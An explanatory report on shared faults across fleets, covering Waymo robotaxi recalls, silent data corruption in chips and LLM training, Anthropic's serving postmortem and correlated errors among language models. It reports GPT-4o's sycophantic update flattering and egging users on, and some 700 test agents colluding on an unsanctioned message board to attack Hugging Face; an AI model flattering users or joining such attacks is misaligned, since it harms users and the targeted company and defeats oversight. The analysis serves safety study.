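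The collisions with the towed pickup gave more direct evidence of a shared fault. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), a tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the program may have predicted the pickup's movement wrongly. One Waymo car touched the pickup, the tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car touched it too. A bad sensor could explain the first collision, but two cars with unrelated faults would be very unlikely to hit the same pickup within minutes.

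Only the school-bus fault was found by comparing rates. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out, because the program had classified the car as being in the bus's way. In October 2025 Waymo's engineers analysed a rise in such events and traced it to the software release of 20 August. Although the cars were all alike, the comparison was possible because the fleet had run a different version a few months earlier.

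NHTSA opened an investigation based on one media report of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA investigators noted that Waymo's cars were covering about 2 million miles a week and judged that there had probably been other similar incidents.

### Which fixes held

None of the later recalls in the table concerns poles or towed vehicles, but this is weak evidence that those two fixes worked. An unrepaired fault that causes an average of one collision over a given distance will cause none over that distance 37% of the time (e^−1).

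The evidence on chains and gates is also incomplete. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) dates the last collision to 11 December 2024, when Waymo was still installing the update. Waymo did not report which software version that car was running.

Cars continued to pass school buses after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by the time of the recall and 23 by late January 2026. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, which examines whether a remedy was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents occurred after the fix, according to *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (The Straits Times).

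The share of Waymo school bus incidents that came after the fix may make the problem look worse than it is. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period after it included roughly 37 school weeks. Even if the fix had cut the weekly rate by three quarters, about half the incidents would have come later, and the fleet was also growing. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that outsiders cannot calculate the actual rates because NHTSA marked its total count as confidential.

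The later incidents may also have other causes. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, describes one from 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the message "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered no, and the car drove past. The recalled fault played no part in that mistake, though incidents from either cause would be counted as a Waymo car passing a school bus.

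Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. During the faulty release it received 12 in about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week. At that rate it would have received about 40 over the roughly 25 school weeks from March to November. If police and bus cameras recorded violations as consistently as before, the rate of violations has clearly fallen.

The freeway fix failed more clearly. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists one entry into a closed construction zone on 11 April 2026, five on 19 April and seven on 18 May. Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated every car by the end of June and then resumed. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that three of its cars drove into a construction zone on US Route 101 on 5 November, and that another tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic the next day.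 California barred the cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped using freeways elsewhere.

Two more recalls followed on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for hand signals from police. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that they covered 4,488 cars, the whole driverless fleet. The Straits Times reports in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that Waymo had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes.

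At the time of filing, the flood recall had only a temporary remedy. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes limits on where and when the cars may drive, which Waymo imposed on 20 April. In May, Waymo still had to pause service in Georgia and Texas because cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The recall covered two generations of the driving system, so running a mix of the two would not have protected the fleet.

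### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Waymo responds to criticism of such incidents by citing its overall safety record. At the time of the school-bus recall, the company claimed 80% fewer injury crashes and 91% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (2025), an earlier peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compares Waymo's crash rate over driverless miles up to January 2025 with a benchmark based on police-reported crashes in the same areas. It found 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries, with a 95% interval from 39% to 99%.

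The interval is wide because such crashes are rare. Two crashes instead of the 13 expected from human drivers is a reduction of 85%, but the exact Poisson interval for a count of two runs from 0.24 to 7.2. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 44% to 98%, even if the figure of 13 were certain.

Such comparisons can be misleading if the robotaxis and the human drivers use different mixes of roads. Waymo began carrying passengers on freeways in 2025 and has withdrawn from them twice since, so its mix keeps changing. If human drivers had four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one on freeways, the benchmark for a fleet with 30% of its miles on freeways should be 0.7 × 4 + 0.3 × 1 = 3.1 crashes per million miles. An analyst who kept using four would conclude that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers was more than a fifth safer.

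Reporting also differs, because people settle many minor crashes without involving the police, while robotaxi operators have to report theirs to NHTSA. If a third of human injury crashes go unrecorded, the true human rate is 1.5 times the recorded one. Correcting for this might change a fleet's estimated reduction in injury crashes from 70% to 80%. The best solution is to compare crashes that are hard to leave out of the records, such as those that deploy an airbag or cause serious injury, although there are fewer of them.

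A third difficulty arises in comparing a robotaxi with a human driver in a single crash. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said that its car had braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before impact, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The model puts the human driver in the same situation as the car, but a careful driver might have approached a busy school more slowly. NHTSA is investigating how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

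Raw accident counts are weak evidence for or against a fleet's safety. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, but its crash rate per million miles is falling, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

The objections probably do not explain a difference as large as the one Waymo reports. But a fleet can have a low crash rate even if every car has the same fault. The school-bus fault was in all 3,067 cars and caused no collisions, so it would not appear in crash statistics. It led to 12 citations over about 14.6 million miles, or one per 1.2 million miles. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so even per encounter the citation rate was probably below 1 in 1,000.

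A shared fault can also do serious harm while the fleet's yearly crash total stays well below that of human drivers. For example, a fleet might have 80 injury crashes a year where human drivers would have 400. If a faulty release caused 50 more in one city in one afternoon, the year's total would be 130, still 68% below the human figure.

### Vehicles, versions and the size of the sample

An analyst can treat a fleet's 100 million miles of driving as a very large sample when estimating how often the current software version fails in the conditions it has met. Predicting how the next version will behave requires knowing how much versions differ, and for that purpose each version counts as one observation, however many miles it has driven.

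A simple model separates the two. Let the measured failure rate of a car be the long-run average, plus a deviation shared by all cars on its version, plus a deviation of its own. If σ_v² is the variance between versions and σ_e² the variance between cars on one version, the average over V versions with N cars each has variance

σ_v²/V + σ_e²/(VN)

More cars shrink only the second term.

Suppose the average rate is 2 incidents per million miles, and the true rates of software versions vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5. In October 2025 NHTSA estimated that Waymo had about 2,000 cars. At that fleet size, each car drives about 1,000 miles a week, or 8,000 miles on a version that stays in service for eight weeks. Poisson variation alone then gives each car's measured rate a variance of σ_e² = 2 ÷ 0.008 = 250.

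| Versions | Cars on each | Total miles | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 300 | 9.6 million | 0.52 |
| 4 | 3,000 | 96 million | 0.29 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 960 million | 0.25 |
| 16 | 750 | 96 million | 0.19 |

Going from 3,000 cars to 30,000 costs ten times as many miles and reduces the error by only an eighth. Spreading the original 96 million miles over 16 versions reduces it by a third. (Releasing more versions is not a safety measure, of course. Each one is another chance to introduce a fault.)

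Adding cars improves the prediction for the next version even less, because that version has its own deviation. The prediction's variance is σ_v² plus the variance of the average, so its standard deviation is 0.58 with 3,000 cars and 0.56 with 30,000, and it cannot fall below 0.5 however many cars there are.

In practice nobody knows σ_v either. If four versions have a sample standard deviation of 0.5, the 95% interval for the true value runs from about 0.28 to 1.9, assuming a normal distribution. A fault like the one with school buses fits that assumption badly, because most releases don't have it.

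For the current version alone, more cars do make the estimated incident rate more precise. In eight weeks, 3,000 cars drive 24 million miles and have about 48 incidents, which gives a standard error of 0.29 incidents per million miles. With 30,000 cars, the standard error falls to 0.09. The estimate applies only to conditions the cars have encountered, so if none has driven on a flooded road, it doesn't measure how the version performs there, however many miles the fleet has driven.

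### Counting miles from earlier versions

The model is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats each version's failure rate as a separate draw. A new release usually keeps most of the old code, so its failure rate should be close to the last one's. Discarding 100 million miles of driving data after a minor change, such as a correction to the wording of an error message, would waste useful evidence.

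The school-bus fault shows that a software change can make a feature fail even if nobody has edited that feature. The feature that kept cars from obstructing buses had caused no such behaviour before the August release, which changed how the program predicted other road users' actions. The old feature then received different predictions and acted on them wrongly. Waymo's system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025, a month before that release, so those miles could not have revealed the fault. An analyst would have been wrong to count them as evidence that the unedited feature would still work after the release.

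A compromise is to give old miles less weight than new ones. If neither version has had a certain kind of failure, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3 ÷ (*T*_new + *w* × *T*_old), where *T*_new and *T*_old are the miles driven by each version and *w* is the weight of an old mile. With 100 million old miles and 5 million new ones, the bound is one failure per 35 million miles if *w* is 1, one per 5 million if it is 0.1, and one per 1.7 million if it is 0. The result depends almost entirely on *w*. Engineers have to justify their choice of *w* by what changed in the program, much as nuclear analysts have to choose ρ when they map an event to a larger group.

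*On Reliability Assessment when a Software-based System is Replaced by a Thought-to-be-better One* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) shows that applying the old system's probabilities to the new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certain to be better.

Engineers think the old version is equally likely to be good, with one failure per 100 million miles, or bad, with one per million. They are sure that if the old version was bad, the new one is ten times better, with one failure per 10 million miles. The new version then drives 5 million miles without a failure.

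| | Using the old probabilities | Using the improved ones |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of no failure if bad | e^−5 = 0.7% | e^−0.5 = 61% |
| Chance that it is bad, given no failure | 0.7% | 39% |
| Expected failure rate | 1 per 59 million miles | 1 per 22 million miles |

With the old probabilities, 5 million clean miles almost rule out a bad version. But the improvement has made a bad version harder to detect, so the same miles are weaker evidence against one.

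Past operation can still support a cautious expansion. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) work out the reasoning in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation*. In a simple version, engineers start with a probability P₀ that the program lacks a certain fault. If the fault is present, it causes failures at an unknown rate λ. After *T* miles without a failure, the chance of another *t* miles without one is

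(P₀ + (1 − P₀)e^(−λ(*T*+*t*))) ÷ (P₀ + (1 − P₀)e^(−λ*T*))

They then use the λ that makes this chance smallest. With P₀ at 90%, the chance of doubling the mileage without a failure is at least 97.4%, and the chance of adding a tenth to it without a failure is at least 99.6%. The worst λ is in the middle range, where failures are rare enough not to have happened yet but common enough to happen soon.

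This gives an operator a reason to expand in small steps relative to the miles already driven. The 90% must come from evidence other than driving, such as design reviews and simulation, and engineers need to justify it again for each new version. A brief trial of the new version may not help much. At a rate of one citation for passing a school bus per 1.2 million miles, a 600,000-mile trial would have had about a 61% chance of producing no such citation.

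### The San Francisco power cut

In December 2025, a major power failure knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco, and Waymo's cars froze and blocked other traffic (Lung and Carlson, 2026, *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*). This looks like a common-cause failure rather than a cascade, since the cars ran the same program and met the same unusual condition at the same time.

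It is better to compare Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco with human drivers there, who faced the same dark traffic lights, than with robotaxis in other cities, which run the same program. If the human drivers kept moving while the robotaxis stood still, the fault lies in how Waymo's program or its support staff handle dark traffic lights.

The support staff matter because cars can share them. On an ordinary day, few cars need help, and they get an answer quickly. But if 800 cars reach a dark traffic light within ten minutes and each sends one question, staff who can answer 40 a minute will still have 400 cars waiting at the end of that time, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. The streets are blocked even if every answer is correct and every car obeys it. The cars depend on one supply, like two pumps on one switchboard, and the problem gets worse as the fleet grows.

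The number of past power cuts matters more than the number of cars or miles for predicting how the fleet will handle the next one. The construction-zone incidents present the same problem on a smaller scale. Waymo listed 13, but they happened on only three days, with seven on one day in the Bay Area, so they provide much less evidence about how the program handles closed lanes than 13 separate incidents would. Engineers can add to such a small sample by simulating many kinds of power cuts and road closures, provided they simulate the whole fleet at once, including the queue for remote help.

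## Faulty processors and served language models: telling hardware, infrastructure and weights apart

Comparing machines in a fleet that all run the same program is a very good way to find a faulty machine, but it cannot reveal a fault in the program. Google and Meta have used this method to find processors that compute wrong results without crashing or reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Companies that run language models have a harder problem, because a bad answer can come from a chip, the software that delivers the model to users, or the model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour).

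### Finding the processor that disagrees

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a case at Meta, then called Facebook, in which files went missing from a database. Before decompressing a file, a program calculated its size. One machine sometimes got zero for files that were not empty, so the program skipped them, and the machine's logs showed nothing wrong.

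Engineers recorded every step on every machine until they found the one causing the error. They then ran the calculation on that machine alone, one core at a time (a core is a part of a processor that can run a program by itself). The error occurred only on core 59, and only for some numbers. Core 59 correctly calculated the whole-number part of 1.1^52 as 142, but for 1.1^53 it gave 0 instead of 156. The engineers cut 430,000 lines of machine instructions down to 60 that still produced the error. They then ran this short test on other machines and found more faulty ones.

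The general screening method works as follows:

1. Engineers choose calculations with known correct results and vary the inputs at random, because the errors depend on the data.
2. They run the calculations on as many machines as possible. They can use machines that are already out of service for maintenance, take each machine out on a schedule, such as every 15 days, or run very short tests alongside normal work.
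3. They compare the results with the known ones and investigate any machine that disagrees.

Maintenance periods cost little but miss machines that rarely need maintenance, while a schedule covers every machine at the price of lost working time.

Meta found hundreds of faulty processors in hundreds of thousands of machines, a rate that *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) puts at about 1 in 1,000. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reports a few faulty cores per several thousand machines at Google. The most detailed figures are in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025), also from Google. It estimates that about 5,000 chips per million have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, and that about 1,000 per million corrupt data silently. The industry expects all such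 defects together to affect no more than 100–500 chips per million.

Across 11 of Google's computing platforms, the rate of chips that silently corrupt data ranged from 318 to 1,857 per million. These rates are not a fair ranking of the platforms because Google divided by the number of chips, not their operating time, and older platforms had longer to accumulate failures. Some platforms may also have low rates only because their tests are less thorough.

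The median faulty processor gave 820,000 wrong results per billion hours of checking, or about one every 1,220 hours. If errors came at random at that rate, a ten-minute factory test would catch such a chip about once in 7,300 attempts. A 95% chance of catching it would take about 3,660 hours, or five months, by the 3/*T* rule. The real odds vary, because some tests trigger a particular defect much more readily than others. But the calculation helps explain why, on one platform, testing before deployment found only 12% of the faulty machines.

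The largest share on that platform, 49%, was found through crashes and other warning signs, which software bugs can also cause. Google's staff therefore look at where the crashes occur. A software bug tends to cause crashes in the same function on any core, whereas a hardware defect is usually confined to one core and can affect many functions. For example, staff may suspect a core if the operating system has crashed at least five times in 30 days, with at least 80% of the crashes on that core and in three or more different functions.

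Under the null model, crashes fall on cores at random, so at least four out of five crashes on a 64-core machine would hit the same core about once in 53,000 cases. When Google tested the suspected cores further, over 70% corrupted data silently. Fewer than 10% were false alarms, and the rest remained undecided.

These methods work because most processors are sound. If a chip's design were wrong, every chip of that type could give 0 for 1.1^53, and comparing them would not reveal the error. Mitra and colleagues count design bugs separately from manufacturing defects, but the two are hard to tell apart. Google sends fewer than 10% of its faulty chips back to the manufacturers, and in 36% of those cases the manufacturer finds nothing wrong. One possible reason is that some of these chips have a design bug, which every chip of the same type would share. Another is that manufacturers often cannot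 run the program that failed.

### Silent errors in training runs

Training a large language model means running one program on thousands of chips for weeks. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 graphics processors and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta attributed six of them to silent data corruption, an average of one every nine days. Google expected silent data corruption every week or two when it trained its first Gemini models.

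Google's chip figures lead to a similar answer. If 1 in 1,000 chips is faulty, a run on 16,384 chips includes about 16 faulty ones. Known faulty AI chips gave a wrong result about once in 1,092 hours of training, so 16 of them would together give one about every three days. Meta's count may be lower because screening had already removed some faulty chips, or because some errors went unnoticed.

During training, the chips exchange results at every step, which spreads one chip's error to the others. This makes the problem worse, according to *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). After the exchange, every machine can hold the same wrong number, so engineers have to compare results from before the exchange to find where the error came from.

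*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on that family of models, describes how the company finds faulty chips during training. If the measurements from a training step look suspicious, the system immediately repeats the step in a way that lets working chips reproduce their results exactly. It then compares checksums, which are short numbers calculated from each chip's intermediate results. This identifies a faulty chip within minutes, whereas finding one in earlier runs could take many hours.

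The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats involved real hardware corruption, so it detected corruption in about one step in 6,700. In the other 94%, the chips were presumably working correctly and the odd measurements came from the training data or the model.

ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, also replays identical work to find faulty machines, but it doesn't always identify exactly which ones are faulty before removing them. In a job with 9,600 graphics processors, it removes a group of eight machines even though usually only one or two are faulty. This takes some working machines out of the job but lets the job resume sooner.

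Ma, Pei and colleagues studied what happens when a faulty machine stays in use. They obtained 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption and 15 that had passed, and trained identical models on pairs of one faulty and one sound server. Sound servers all gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair came from the faulty server.

The faulty servers had very different error rates. On the worst, 2.9% of the values in one type of calculation were wrong. On another, fewer than one in 100 trillion were wrong in any type, and three servers made no errors in that experiment. The measurements also affected how often errors occurred. One server rarely made errors when the researchers compared every calculation, but made them at every training step when they compared only once per step. The researchers think the frequent comparisons reduced the load on the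 chips.

When the researchers trained models from scratch, the training loss, the usual measure of progress, was practically the same on all the servers, but the weights drifted apart. In most cases this did little harm. When the researchers trained an existing model further to answer questions, the faulty servers changed its answers no more than reshuffling the training data did. But on one server the loss jumped near the end of training, and the resulting model got every question in one test wrong.

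*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd and Wiesner, 2026) found that repeating the latest training step whenever an update looks harmful can limit the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. However, it is hard to tell which updates are harmful. *TrainSDC* (2026) reports that a large immediate error is not necessarily the worst, because some errors fade while others bias later updates.

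If a faulty chip causes an error that survives training, the error becomes part of the weights. The company then copies those weights to all its servers, so every copy has the same damage, even if it runs on perfect chips, and comparing servers cannot reveal it.

### Crossing hardware, software and weights

To find the faulty layer, engineers can change one layer at a time and keep the others the same. For language models, one layer is the serving system, the machines and programs that receive users' requests, run the model and return its answers.

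| Kept the same | Changed | If failures follow the change, suspect | If failures occur everywhere, suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Machine, same type of chip | A defective chip | The software or the chip's design |
| Software | Type of chip | The chip's design, or the compiler that translates programs for it | The software |
| Hardware | Software version | The version that fails | The hardware, or code that both versions share |
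| Weights | Serving system | Routing, settings, compiler or chips | The weights, or something all the systems share |
| Serving system | Weights | The weights that fail | The serving system, or a fault in both sets of weights |

Some faults occur only when two layers interact, such as hardware and software. According to the abstract of *Cores that don't count*, small changes to a program can greatly change how reliably a defective core runs it. An operator could look for this effect by updating two machines and measuring the share of wrong results before and after.

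| | Old software | New software |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Machine B | 0.1% | 3% |

An engineer who looks only at machine B will blame the update, and one who looks only at the new software will blame the machine. The four figures together show that the failures need both. Statisticians call this an interaction and measure it as the difference between two differences:

(3% − 0.1%) − (0.1% − 0.1%) = 2.9 percentage points

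Either going back to the old software or replacing machine B would stop the failures, so a successful repair doesn't prove that the engineer repaired the faulty layer.

Served language models are also harder to compare than processors because they have no single correct output. A model generates its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and usually picks each one at random from the more probable candidates. Two working servers with the same weights can therefore answer the same question differently, so one disagreement is weak evidence of a fault. Engineers have to compare rates of bad answers instead, and those rates are subject to sampling error, which exact comparison of processors avoids.

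### Three overlapping faults at Anthropic

Anthropic runs its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's graphics processors and Google's TPUs. Customers can use the models through Anthropic's Claude API, Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults that made some answers worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Where | Requests affected | Fixed |
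|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | All three services | Sonnet 4: 0.8% at first, 16% in the worst hour; at most 0.18% on Bedrock and under 0.0004% on Vertex AI | 4–18 September |
| Output corruption | 25 August | Claude API, on TPUs | Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4; share not given | 2 September |
| Compiler fault | 25 or 26 August | Claude API, on TPUs | Haiku 3.5, probably Opus 3 and possibly Sonnet 4; share not given | 4–12 September |

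The routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long texts. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests across servers, which accidentally sent many more short requests to the long-text servers.

A wrong setting on the TPU servers caused the output corruption. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so an English answer might contain a Thai word, or code might contain an obvious error.

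The compiler fault took several steps to appear:

1. The models calculated token probabilities with 16-bit numbers, but the TPU compiler carried out some operations with 32 bits. The operations could then disagree about which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out.
2. In December 2024, Anthropic noticed missing tokens and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to remove the mismatch and took out the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary.
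4. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper fault in a fast method for finding the most probable tokens. Depending on the model's configuration and how many requests the server handled together, this method sometimes gave completely wrong results.

The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The fault also changed when engineers switched on debugging tools, much as frequent comparisons changed the errors on the faulty server in the training study. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors, which pointed to the TPU compiler.

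### Why the overlap made diagnosis difficult

In late August, a Sonnet 4 user on the Claude API could have been affected by all three faults, while a Bedrock user could have been affected only by the routing error. Comparing the two services would have shown that Sonnet 4 was worse on the Claude API, but would not have separated the effects of the three faults. Users' reports were also confusing, because symptoms differed and many people saw no problem.

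Comparing models on the Claude API would have separated the faults better. Only the corruption affected Opus 4.1, and only the compiler fault affected Haiku 3.5, where Anthropic first observed it. Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that the company added Opus 3 to the list of affected models on 12 September. It could never reproduce the compiler fault on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there as a precaution.

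The routing error was hard to find partly because it affected only a small share of requests at first. Suppose 10% of answers are normally bad, but 30% are bad when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall share of bad answers rises only from 10% to 10.16%. Engineers would need about 280,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it for the difference to reach two standard errors. With 16% misrouted, about 800 from each period would be enough.

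If they sorted the answers by type of server, they would be comparing 30% with 10%, and 100 answers from each type would be plenty. But to sort them, they would first have to suspect the routing, or have a record of which server handled each request and a reason to look at it.

The fault affected a larger share of users than of requests. While it lasted, about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Even if only 0.8% of requests are misrouted, someone who sends 45 independently routed requests has a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server. Some users therefore had many bad answers in a row, and an analyst who counted each one as a separate failure would have overstated the evidence.

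Anthropic runs standard tests and normally tries changes on a small group first, but the tests didn't detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's change in how requests were distributed among servers.

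Anthropic corrected the routing and the wrong setting, and replaced the fast method for finding probable tokens with an exact one, accepting a small loss of efficiency. It added tests for unexpected characters and developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It also said it would run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use. A test on a correctly configured server cannot detect that requests are being routed to a different one.

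### A GPT-4o fault that every server shared

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). By Sunday the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model.

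The fault came from training, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour answers that agree with the user. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, although each change had looked beneficial by itself.

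After OpenAI released the GPT‑4o update, every server ran the same new weights, so comparing data centres or types of chip would have shown no difference. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that 500 million people use ChatGPT each week, but even that much data would not have helped, because no servers were still running the old weights for comparison.

The useful comparison was between the old and new weights, and OpenAI made it before the release.

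| Test before release | Result | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of the release tests specifically measured flattery |
| Trial with a small number of users (A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version | It relied on signals such as ratings, which flattery can raise |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Nobody explicitly reported flattery |

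OpenAI released the update because the user trial had gone well, and later called the release the wrong decision. The trial compared users on the old weights with users on the new ones, a contrast that a comparison between servers lacks. But OpenAI measured whether users approved, and people may approve of being flattered.

More users would not have helped, because their ratings would only have strengthened the evidence that users preferred the new version, even though it was worse. If 82% of ratings for the new version were positive, compared with 80% for the old one, the new version would be ahead by 3.6 standard errors with 10,000 ratings for each, and by 36 with a million.

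Changing the system prompt reduced much of the harm without changing the weights. As with the two machines, a repair in one layer had eased a fault in another. The stronger evidence that the weights were at fault is that OpenAI had changed the training and solved the problem by restoring the earlier model.

OpenAI has since begun adding tests for flattery to its release process, which should catch a repeat of this fault. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if user trials look good. OpenAI will have to rely more on its expert testers to catch faults that nobody has thought to measure, since their vague unease was its only warning before the April release.

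### Seven hundred agents on one message board

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents when many of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days that three investigators spent at OpenAI. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. That is 58%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 61% if the agents acted independently. But they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on a board they were not supposed to have, so their decisions were not independent. For estimating how often such attacks will happen, the incident is therefore closer to one event than to 700. Shared weights may have inclined the agents to act alike, as in a common-cause failure, or a few agents may have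 drawn in the others, as in a cascade, or both. The count of 700 is consistent with either explanation. To separate them, investigators could run the same agents without any contact, see how many attempt something similar, and repeat the test with different weights. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine both whether copies of a model colluded and whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour.

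## Correlated errors across language models: what counts as independent

Copies of one language model share all its faults, so an operator who wants an independent check has to use a different model. For example, one company's model might write a program and another company's model might review it. As with separately written programs, the review helps only if the two models fail on different inputs. Researchers have measured how much models' errors overlap on thousands of test questions, but they disagree about how much overlap independent models would show.

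### How often two models give the same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on multiple-choice exam questions from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face and the other, HELM, by Stanford University.

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, when both models are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
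| Expected if models picked wrong options at random | 12.7% | 33.3% |

They also had 20 models rate how well the résumé fitted the job description in 1,800 pairings. Measured against human ratings, the errors of two average models from different companies correlated at about 0.65.

On the Hugging Face questions, two models from the same company gave the same wrong answer 6.6 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture did so 7.6 points more often. On HELM, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average shared wrong answers 13.5 points more often than an average pair, while having the same developer added only 2.2 points. Buying from two companies therefore removes only a little of the overlap, and in one case it removed almost none. A Google model and one from the company Writer were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM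 questions, and they gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no published connection between the two.

The baseline in the table's last row assumes that all wrong options are equally likely to be chosen, which is seldom true of exam questions. Suppose three quarters of wrong answers go to one option and the rest split evenly between the other two. Two models with nothing in common would then give the same wrong answer 0.75² + 0.125² + 0.125² = 59% of the time when both are wrong, almost the figure for HELM. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, often because one wrong option was attractive. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike and ignores differences in difficulty between questions.

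Another common measure adjusts for accuracy. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are usually right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) ÷ (1 − c_exp)

where c_obs is the observed agreement and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models with the same accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂. With four options per question, c_exp is *p*₁*p*₂ + (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) ÷ 3. A κ of 0 means that the models agree as often as independent ones would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. Two models with 90% accuracy would agree on 81% of questions by chance, and two with 50% accuracy on 33%. If each pair actually agrees on 90%, κ is 0.46 for the accurate pair and 0.85 for the other. Where a model's probabilities for each option are available, Goel and colleagues use those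 instead of its single chosen answer. Their baseline still treats all questions as equally hard.

### How many independent opinions a group is worth

When several models each estimate a number and an analyst averages the results, correlated errors do not cancel. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, then *N* estimates are worth as much as

*N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) applies this to rough numerical estimates by small models. Errors from different models correlated at 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones, and no number of additional models would raise that above 1.69. Two estimates from the same model correlated at 0.906, which makes 30 of them worth 1.1. Models of the same family were not distinguishably more alike than others, in contrast to what Kim and colleagues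 found.

The models' errors may be correlated because the models learned from similar text, because some questions would mislead anyone, or because the answer key is wrong. An audit flagged possible answer-key errors in 5.5% of the questions, but removing those questions barely changed the models' average errors, so the key is not the main cause.

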